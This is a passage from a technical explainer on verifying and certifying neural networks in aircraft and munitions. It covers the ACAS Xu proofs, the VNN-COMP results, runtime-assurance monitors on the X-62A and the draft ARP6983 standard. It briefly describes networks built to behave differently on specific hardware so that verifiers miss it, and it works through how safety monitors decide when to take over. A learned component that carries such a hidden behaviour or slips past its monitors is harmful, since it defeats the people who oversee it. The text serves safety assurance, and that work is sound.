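| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: "clear" is never best | 42 | Proved for all | 8 |
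| Slower aircraft ahead, moving away: "clear" is never best | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 |
| Aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear" is best | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 |
| Three other properties, each for one region | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 28 each |

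The last failure was a real fault. The network's output differed from the lookup table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous instruction, so after advising a turn, they may keep advising it even when the other aircraft is far away. The verifier's results were correct, but the property did not describe what the engineers needed. A proof can verify that a network satisfies a property, but somebody still has to validate the property itself.

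A counterexample also doesn't show how common a failure is. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* found at least 23,547 violations of the second property in one network, with inputs rounded to three decimal places.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy because it only requires running the network once. But no known method can always quickly find a counterexample or show that none exists. Such a method could also be used to quickly solve every other problem in the large class called NP. A verifier may therefore finish on one network and run out of time on another of the same size.

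### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 sets of problems, including power systems, image recognition and aircraft control. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear bounds like the one in the worked example, tightens them, and splits the problem where they are still too loose.

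α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Some of these problems had originally taken days. The runner-up, Vibecheck, came from a team at Stony Brook University that built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

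The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The competition set 18 problems for this network, each about small changes to photographs, and α,β-CROWN solved them all.

However, a network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. Another set of problems used traffic-sign recognition networks with at most 1.8 million parameters and weights mostly restricted to +1 and −1. The best tool found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of the 45.

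Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such results, partly because of a late programming error, while α,β-CROWN had a single one and Vibecheck had none. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A weapons programme has good reason to ask for the same, since an error in the verifier could lead it to approve a faulty network.

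### Correct instructions can still lead to a collision

The ten ACAS Xu properties concern single instructions, but an aircraft receives a new one every second, and each turn changes the situation for the next instruction. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a proof of safety must therefore include the aircraft's motion. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that nobody had yet proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

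Bak and Tran (2022) attempted that proof in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that always flies straight. They started from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network.

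They usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed on these paths too. In one case, the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of the way of a faster aircraft behind it when the system turned it back into the faster aircraft's path.

Random testing was much worse at finding such cases. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained none.

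Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe for a narrower range of speeds, with the unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They had to check 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. They also found that the original networks allowed another near-collision at 964 feet per second. The networks came from an early prototype, so these failures don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

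### Proofs about pictures

For image recognisers, researchers usually prove local robustness. They take one picture with a known label, allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, and prove that the label stays the same. In symbols, for a picture x and every altered picture x′:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(x′) = label(x)

This rules out adversarial inputs of that size around that picture. With ε = 0.005, for example, the proof would rule out the earlier attack that shifted every pixel by that amount.

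Even for small changes, robustness can be proved for only some pictures, and a network trained to resist larger changes can be much less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to resist changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, labelled 85% of unaltered test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove 60% both correct and robust, and ran out of time on another 14%. A similar network, trained to resist changes of 8/255, or about 3% of the range, labelled 58% correctly, and 35% were proved robust.

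Camouflage netting and the munition's own movement both change a picture by much more than 3%. In one set of 100 competition problems, tools had to check whether a recogniser's label stays the same when the camera moves by tiny distances, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A munition diving at 50 metres per second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in 0.2 millionths of a second. The best tools solved 99 of the problems.

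A robustness proof also depends on the label of the original picture. If someone has labelled an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, the verifier may prove that the network makes this mistake consistently. Even a million robustness proofs cover only pictures that are close to one of the million originals.

### Geometry has a formula, but "combatant" does not

"Closer than 500 feet" can be defined using numbers that an aircraft's sensors measure, but "is a combatant" cannot be defined using pixels. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked can depend on which force they belong to, what they are doing, and whether they are wounded or trying to surrender, and some of those facts may not appear in the picture. One of two identical pictures could show a soldier and the other a civilian in a borrowed military jacket, and no formula that uses only the pixels can distinguish them.

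The same problem affects "armoured vehicle" to a lesser extent. Anyone who had a formula that accepted every picture of an armoured vehicle and rejected all others could use it for targeting instead of a neural network.

Another set of competition problems partly avoids this limitation. One network generates road pictures with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The input condition applies to the distance and four numbers that vary the scene, so the proof covers many different pictures instead of only those close to one picture. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems.

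But the proof applies only to pictures that the first network can generate. If that network has never produced a vehicle under netting, the proof doesn't cover vehicles under netting. The method works well for distance because distance can be measured, but to generate pictures of "combatants", engineers would have to train the first network on people's judgements about who is one, and any mistakes in those judgements would carry over into the proof.

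### The computer inside the weapon

A verifier normally assumes exact arithmetic, but a weapon's computer rounds its results. In the common single-precision format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Chips that do many calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time.

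*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one because of rounding. Small rounding differences matter mainly near a limit. The two-neuron steering network reaches exactly 2 degrees per second, so a rounding error could take it slightly over a limit of 2. If the real limit is 2.1, engineers can prove that the ideal network stays within 2 and keep the remaining 0.1 as a margin.

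A margin may not protect against sabotage. Szász and colleagues built networks that behaved differently on particular hardware, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this. A programme that buys a network from an outside supplier should therefore specify the hardware and software that will run it, and repeat the verification if either changes. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places and makes rounding errors easier to bound.

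Engineers can also round the network's inputs, as Bak and Tran did. The network then behaves much like a large lookup table, and engineers can run every entry instead of reasoning about the neurons. If they do this on the weapon's own computer, and that computer always gives the same answer to the same input, the results include any rounding errors in its arithmetic. The method is practical only for networks with a few inputs, so it cannot handle camera images.

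### Where a proof is worth requiring

Despite these limits, proof is still worth pursuing for functions that engineers can describe in numbers, and steering is the clearest candidate. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 12 problems about whether a controller keeps a system within its safety limits when it starts from any state in a specified range. Two tools solved all 80 problems about the stability of a small drone's controller, although these problems used a small neural network to approximate the drone's motion.

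Geofencing, which keeps the munition inside its authorised area, shows how such a proof would work. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres per second and the verifier proves that, within 150 metres of the boundary, the network always commands a turn away from it at 20 degrees per second. The turn's radius is the speed divided by the turn rate in radians per second, 50 / 0.349, or about 143 metres. If the network makes ten decisions a second, the munition may travel 5 metres before the turn starts. A munition flying straight at the boundary would then come within about 2 metres of it before heading back.

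The calculation also shows that a position error of 3 metres, a tailwind or a slow control surface would be enough to put the munition outside the area, and the proof accounts for none of these. Engineers would need to start the turn earlier and test whether the munition really turns at 20 degrees per second. They could also add runtime assurance, a simple monitor that takes over when the munition gets too close to the boundary.

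Arming is easier still, because the rule fits in three lines of ordinary code, so a designer should first have to justify using a network for it. Even for ACAS Xu, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes replacing the networks with a branching series of yes-or-no tests. If a learned component does control arming, a proof that it never permits arming within the safe distance is a reasonable minimum requirement.

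The civil aviation industry is also interested in this kind of evidence. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed problems to the competition and argues that safety-critical learned functions will need high-assurance verification to be approved.

Proofs for steering could make a weapon look safer than it is. A munition with verified steering will fly accurately to whatever its recogniser selects, even if the recogniser has mistaken a school bus for a target. A programme should therefore record each proof against the specific hazard it addresses, such as leaving the authorised area, and not count it as evidence that the recogniser is safe. A steering proof could supply some of the evidence that MIL-STD-882E's code analysis can't provide when reviewers can't interpret the network's weights. For the recogniser, the programme would still have to rely on testing, limits on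 where the munition may be used, and whatever checks an operator has time to make.

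## Learned flight control inside fixed safety limits on the X-62A

Engineers who can't prove that a learned controller is safe can instead limit what it is able to do. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, did this on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. From December 2022 they let agents (programs trained by machine learning) fly the aircraft in mock combat.

### The flights of 2022 and 2023

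The X-62A, also called VISTA, has flown since the 1990s as an airborne simulator that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), a specially trained pilot in the back seat flies to the height and speed needed for a test, and a second person in the front loads an AI agent from a tablet. The back-seat pilot can shut the agent off at any time and return to the normal F-16 controls.

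The first agents fought simulated opponents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), two programmes made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme trained agents for dogfights, and AFRL's own programme trained them for combat beyond visual range.

DARPA's programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, first defending, then attacking, then meeting it nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

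Safety pilots were aboard throughout and never had to switch an agent off during the dogfights. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials would not say who won, citing "national security reasons". Fortune (2024) later reported that some versions were already beating human pilots. Kohler's account omits how often the aircraft's automatic limits took control away from an agent, and that figure would be more useful to a safety engineer than the score.

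The flights alone are weak evidence that the agents were safe. Even if each of the 21 flights counts as an independent trial without a failure, together they rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The flights also didn't all test the same version of the agents, because engineers reprogrammed them almost daily and crews sometimes switched between versions in the air.

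The agents learned to dogfight through billions of simulated engagements, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that these simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The developers added one before the live flights. The aircraft still needed protection against any other omissions they had missed.

### How runtime assurance works

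That protection is called runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain the general design in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial led by the Air Force Research Laboratory. A simple version repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller, here the learned agent, proposes a command. The design does not assume that the command is safe.
2. A monitor predicts where the aircraft will be if it follows that command until the next check.
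3. A switching rule asks whether a backup controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there. If so, the agent's command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the backup takes over with a manoeuvre that engineers have verified, such as rolling level and pulling up.

The third step matters because an aircraft can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time.

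The X-62A's version monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that engineers proved these "safety trips" in the late 1990s and left them unchanged when they installed the agents. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

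The experimental system is also separate from the F-16's own flight controls, so a fault in an agent should not disable the controls the safety pilot needs.

### How early the monitor must act

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 metres and is descending at 100 metres per second. The backup needs one second to roll the wings level, during which the descent continues. It then slows the descent by 20 metres per second every second, about twice the acceleration of gravity. With descent rate v, the height it needs is:

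height needed = v × 1 + v² / (2 × 20)

At 100 metres per second, the aircraft loses 100 + 250 = 350 metres of altitude. A monitor that intervened only when the aircraft reached 1,000 metres would let it sink to 650 metres.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, its rule looks like this:

```
next = predicted state after 0.1 seconds of the agent's command
if next.height - height_needed(next.descent_rate) >= 1000:
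    use the agent's command
else:
    use the backup
```

At 1,360 metres, the agent commands the same steady descent. The monitor allows it because the aircraft will be at 1,350 metres at the next check, and the backup could still level it out at exactly 1,000 metres from there. At 1,350 metres, the same command would take the aircraft to 1,340 metres, and the backup could then level it out only at 990 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup starts.

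The monitor's decision depends on the command as well as the height. If the agent at 1,360 metres instead steepened the descent to 102 metres per second, then at the next check the aircraft would need 362 metres to level out and would do so at about 988 metres. The monitor would have to refuse this command one check earlier.

The height needed grows quickly with the descent rate.

| Descent rate (metres per second) | Height needed (metres) | Backup must start by (metres) |
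|---|---|---|
| 50 | 113 | 1,113 |
| 100 | 350 | 1,350 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

These figures depend on the accuracy of the model used to calculate them. If a damaged or heavily loaded aircraft can slow its descent at only half the assumed rate, the backup that starts at 1,350 metres levels out at 750. Engineers therefore add a margin, but a larger margin leaves the agent less airspace. In combat, an enemy who knew the floor could also escape by flying beneath it, so commanders may press for a smaller margin.

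### Ground-collision avoidance as a precedent

F-16s already used runtime assurance to protect human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force began fitting in 2014, predicts when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls it up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 rescue in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning and two radio calls from the instructor had no effect. The system took over at about the time of the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

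The monitor would work the same way whether the aircraft was diving because of an unconscious pilot, a badly trained network or a programming error. That makes it attractive for controllers that nobody can fully analyse.

A newer system tested on the X-62A avoids the sudden switch. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe mixing the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

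λ is the backup's share of control. It is close to 0 far from any limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose λ is 0.75 in a shallow descent, the pilot pushes for 0.2 g and the backup commands 1.4 g. The aircraft receives 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.1 g, which is just enough to start levelling out.

Over five flights in September 2024, pilots tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence. The system kept the aircraft within all three limits. The measured g-force slightly exceeded its limits because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the simplified model. The system also began to act rather far above the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against it.

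A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew these tests. Having a person try to break the limits is a demanding test, but an agent might produce rapid sequences of commands that no person would try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a related safety system with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### What a standard can ask of the small part

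When the dogfights became public in 2024, the test pilot school's commandant, James Valpiani, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Runtime assurance avoids part of that problem because a standard can require less verification of the agent and the most verification of the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, which are small enough to trace, test thoroughly and perhaps prove correct.

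The standards body ASTM takes this approach in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The practice covers functions not built to traditional aerospace standards. According to the AI Standards Hub summary, a safety assessment sets the level of rigor that the components providing the assurance must meet. Regulators and industry contributed to the work, and staff of the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center co-wrote a paper on its revision with Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues.

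This separation also makes updates much easier. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the primary controller without repeating the safety verification. A retrained network normally needs testing as a whole, but on the X-62A the limits stayed the same whichever agent was flying. AFRL's programme could therefore revise an agent and fly it again within hours.

It also explains an apparent contradiction about the software. Kohler calls the changed code "flight-critical", while *VISTA*, a test pilot school briefing (Thurling and Landers, 2001), labels the aircraft's earlier experimental computers "NOT safety of flight critical". Such software steers the aircraft, but an error in it should not be enough to cause a crash.

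The agent's quality still matters. Suppose an agent commands an unsafe dive ten times per flight hour, and the monitor or backup fails in one of every 100,000 such cases. The aircraft will descend below its altitude floor about once in 10,000 hours. If a better agent commands an unsafe dive only once in ten hours, this will happen about once in a million hours with the same monitor and backup. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

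Under MIL-STD-882E, an agent could plausibly fit category 3 if all its commands must pass through an independent monitor and a safety pilot serves as a second safeguard. Its index for a fatal crash would then change from 1 to 2, which would remove the need for code analysis. But this applies only to hazards the monitor covers. An agent that also selects targets would keep its index of 1 for attacks on the wrong target unless another safeguard covered them.

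### Which limits qualify

A monitor needs a property it can measure, a safe state to fall back to, and sensors that don't fail when the agent's do.

| Limit | What the monitor measures | Fallback | Independent source | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Height and descent rate | Level out or climb | Radar altimeter alongside a pressure altimeter | Yes |
| Geofence | Position, speed and heading | Turn back | Inertial navigation alongside satellite navigation | Yes, with a margin for position error |
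| Time | Minutes since launch | Break off and fly to a safe area | Separate clock | Yes |
| Target identity | No direct measurement | Abort the attack | Another sensor, but something must still interpret it | No |

Even a perfect monitor can fail if it shares sensors with the agent. In the altitude example, if both use the same altimeter and it reads 400 metres too high, the backup starts at a true height of 950 metres and the aircraft levels out at 600 metres. Satellite navigation is a greater worry in war because an enemy can jam it or send false signals. Inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements, resists jamming but drifts over time, so the margin inside a geofence has to grow during the flight.

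A safe state can be hard to find for something that can't stop in mid-air. The X-62A gives control to a pilot, but the example munition can't. The munition could circle at a safe height, but only until its battery runs out. If the nearest safe landing area is 12 kilometres away, the munition needs four minutes to reach it at 50 metres per second. A time limit must therefore expire at least four minutes before the battery runs out, and the warhead must be disarmed by the time the munition lands. With such a fallback, legal limits on an attack's area and duration are good candidates for runtime assurance.

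Collision avoidance is less straightforward because it depends on what another aircraft does. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a proposed test in which a neural network flies in formation. It assumes planned scenarios, no adversary and "reasonable" manoeuvres by the lead aircraft, none of which would hold against an enemy fighter.

A simple monitor cannot check whether a target has been identified correctly, because nobody can define an armoured vehicle in pixels. A second network could serve as the monitor, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, and it would no longer be small and fully checked.

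A monitor could still use measurable clues, for example by refusing attacks near a hospital's recorded coordinates or on a vehicle longer than any tank. These rules would prevent some wrong attacks, but they would not stop an attack on an ambulance that was built on a troop carrier's chassis and was away from any hospital.

Aborting is a usable fallback only while the munition has enough height to level out. If the example munition descends at 50 metres per second and can level out as sharply as the aircraft above, it needs about 113 metres of height. If the monitor correctly flags a problem with the target in the last 2.3 seconds before impact, it is too late to abort.

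The 2023 dogfights did not test target identification. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the Defense Department's ethical requirements for the agents included weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. But engineers can describe both largely in terms of position and direction. Human operators locked onto the targets while the agents flew.

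### From the X-62A to uncrewed aircraft

That changed in tests that ended in April 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that agents used live infrared data to intercept a crewed T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, and that this time the AI locked onto the target itself. This gave the learned part a role in sensing, where fixed limits offer less protection. Locking onto a T-38 taking part in a test does not show that an agent can tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one.

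Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel series of tests of "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. It does not explain how the rules work or whether they are independent of the agent. The Air Force is now adding a radar to the X-62A and plans more elaborate tests in early 2027.

The Air Force has also begun flying ordinary F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit under the VENOM programme. In its July announcement, DARPA (2026) emphasises as safety features that a pilot in the cockpit can use a switch to change between human and AI control, and that the kit does not change the jet's core software. The announcement does not mention automatic trips like the X-62A's. If the pilot is the main safeguard, the programme needs evidence that pilots notice trouble and react in time, which the Patriot crews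 often failed to do.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters, have no pilot aboard to take over. The programme has moved quickly since Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests in 2025. In October 2026, an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November, uncrewed jets running Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and practised combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). On 2 December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that another model had launched an air-to-air missile in a test. The Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

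Air & Space Forces Magazine calls these aircraft semi-autonomous because they can manoeuvre on their own but take direction from crewed fighters. In Directive 3000.09, the term means that a person selects each target, and the magazine's description of how the aircraft fly does not show whether that is the case.

The Air Force does not appear to have published a safety design for these uncrewed aircraft as detailed as the one available for the X-62A. A pilot in a nearby fighter could do some of the safety pilot's job, but only through a radio link that an enemy may jam. An uncrewed jet therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the link or on handing control to a pilot. If the jet carries live missiles, the fallback must also specify when the weapons become unusable and where the jet goes next.

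## Civil aviation's draft standard for machine learning

Runtime assurance limits what an unproven controller can do, but engineers still need a way to judge the controller itself. A committee of aviation companies, regulators and universities has been developing one since 2019. Its draft guidance on machine learning would be used alongside DO-178C, the software standard that aircraft makers already follow.

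### Levels, objectives and coverage in DO-178C

Engineers using DO-178C first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. The severity of that effect sets an assurance level from A to E, and each level has its own list of objectives. NASA (2001) describes the testing objectives in a tutorial on the previous edition, DO-178B, and DO-178C keeps them. High-level requirements state what the software must do, while low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code.

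| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements to test | Code coverage to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | High-level and low-level | Every statement, every decision outcome, and modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | High-level and low-level | Every statement and every decision outcome |
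| C | Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | High-level and low-level | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins, or discomfort | High-level only | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Developers must write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and trace each test to a requirement. A tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it does as correct, and can't discover a requirement that nobody implemented.

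The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, is easiest to see on a small decision. This rule for an automatic taxi brake has three conditions:

```
if (sign_seen and moving) or pilot_brakes:
    apply_brakes
```

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | Sign seen | Moving | Pilot brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
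| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the sign, tests 1 and 3 only in the movement, and tests 2 and 4 only in the pilot's action. Each change reverses the result, so each condition independently affects it. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. NASA's tutorial cites aircraft software containing decisions with more than 36 conditions. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years.

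All this is partly meant to find functions that nobody asked for. If the tests cover every requirement and some code still hasn't run, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

A neural network can satisfy the coverage rule even if the tests don't reveal its unintended functions. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note, as Pei and colleagues do, that a single test can reach 100% code coverage. A network trained to find No Entry signs might also report the red disc on a fuel company's lorry. Measuring coverage wouldn't reveal this unintended function, because it has no code of its own that the tests could leave unexecuted.

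*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that DO-178C also deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software. Designers give hardware a maximum failure rate, but for software they show that they looked for errors as thoroughly as the software's level requires. A trained network usually still has some errors, so a standard for machine learning also has to address how many are acceptable.

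### A draft still waiting for publication

SAE International, based in the United States, calls the new document ARP6983, and its European partner EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which applied parts of an interim version to object detection, gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date of the first public version. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators.

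The document is still an unpublished draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives it a target date of 31 December 2026 and lists the working group's next meeting as 7 December. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, have a target date of June 2027, so the first users may have to work without them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) cites the American version as AS 6983, a draft standard, but its designation now begins with "ARP", for aerospace recommended practice.

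The August 2025 presentation describes Draft 7, and details may have changed since. The draft covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic control. It applies only to supervised learning and only up to level C. It excludes information security and human factors. A second issue is due to cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

### From the operating conditions to the deployed model

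The draft's basic unit is the machine-learning constituent, one or more models together with the data processing they need. In the example munition, this would include the program that resizes each camera frame, the network, and the rule that turns the network's score into the label "armoured vehicle". Assessors treat these parts as a whole. If the resizing program blurs small vehicles, the network may miss them even though it performs well on sharp pictures.

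Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The draft adds another V for learning, which makes a W:

1. Engineers derive the constituent's requirements from those of the whole system and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect, label and check data, then divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
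3. They design and train the model and verify its performance.
4. They build the trained model into software and hardware, using DO-178C and the corresponding hardware standard.
5. They test the constituent as part of the system.

The operational design domain therefore determines which data the developers need. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, makes a similar demand in the second issue of its guidance on machine learning (March 2024). It calls for one description of the conditions in which the whole system operates and a more detailed one for the learned constituent. For the munition, the first might specify daylight flights over farmland, and the second would add the vehicle's size in pixels, the camera angle and the amount of motion blur.

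Ranges alone are not enough, because data can cover every range and still miss combinations of conditions. For example, pictures of snow at noon and dry fields at dusk cover both kinds of ground and both times of day, but none show snow at dusk. Pai also wants the domain to describe how often different inputs occur and to include abnormal and extreme ones, so that a dirty lens or a half-hidden vehicle would be part of the requirement from the start.

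Bezzecchi and colleagues describe European objectives for complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, along with records that let an engineer trace a finished model back through its training runs to the raw data. With these records, an engineer can find, for example, that a batch of mislabelled pictures was used to train a particular version.

EASA calls the whole approach "learning assurance", meaning planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The machine learning constituent must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs it hasn't seen and tolerate disturbances. The definition keeps DO-178C's emphasis on finding development errors but adds measured performance.

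Developers often train a network on large computers and then shrink it to fit the aircraft, so they must also check that the deployed model behaves like the trained one. The single neuron from the training example had weights of 0.59 and −0.02 and gave a tank a score of 0.55. If a chip keeps only one decimal place and always rounds down, the weights become 0.5 and −0.1. The tank's score falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3, and the neuron no longer detects it, even though the chip works as specified.

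Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that testing each piece of software or hardware separately can't establish this match. Engineers have to compare the models after integration, for instance by running the same pictures through both and investigating differences. Programmers can still use DO-178C to check that their code performs the calculations in the description of the trained model, but not to check that the description was worth implementing.

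### Why the model must stop learning

Both the draft and EASA's 2024 guidance cover only models that stop learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and will start with learned AI.

Freezing a model after testing means the test results still apply to the model in use. If munitions instead updated their model weights after every attack, the models in different places would diverge until no single test applied to them all.

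A frozen model can still become less accurate as its surroundings change. Pai notes that the failure rate stays constant only while the mix of inputs is stable. Developers can retrain the model away from the aircraft and release a new version, but they must either show that the old evidence still applies or produce new evidence.

### Europe's rules and America's individual approvals

EASA published its guidance before approving many products. The guidance sorts applications by how much authority people give them. At Level 1, AI assists a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, the AI can act while a person oversees and can override it. Level 3 covers systems with limited human involvement or none. These levels are separate from the A to E levels for severity. A network that only draws boxes around vehicles would resemble Level 1, and a munition that picks its own target would resemble Level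 3.

The 2024 guidance stops at Level 2. EASA will initially accept supervised learning on aircraft only up to assurance level C, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only up to level D. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a proposed third issue of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3.

Binding rules are following more slowly. EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, according to a conference paper by the agency (EASA, 2026). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

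The FAA prefers to learn from individual products. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needed more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software is at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) had argued that existing rules could accommodate such cases. The company gave the FAA details of the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the two agreed on how to show compliance.

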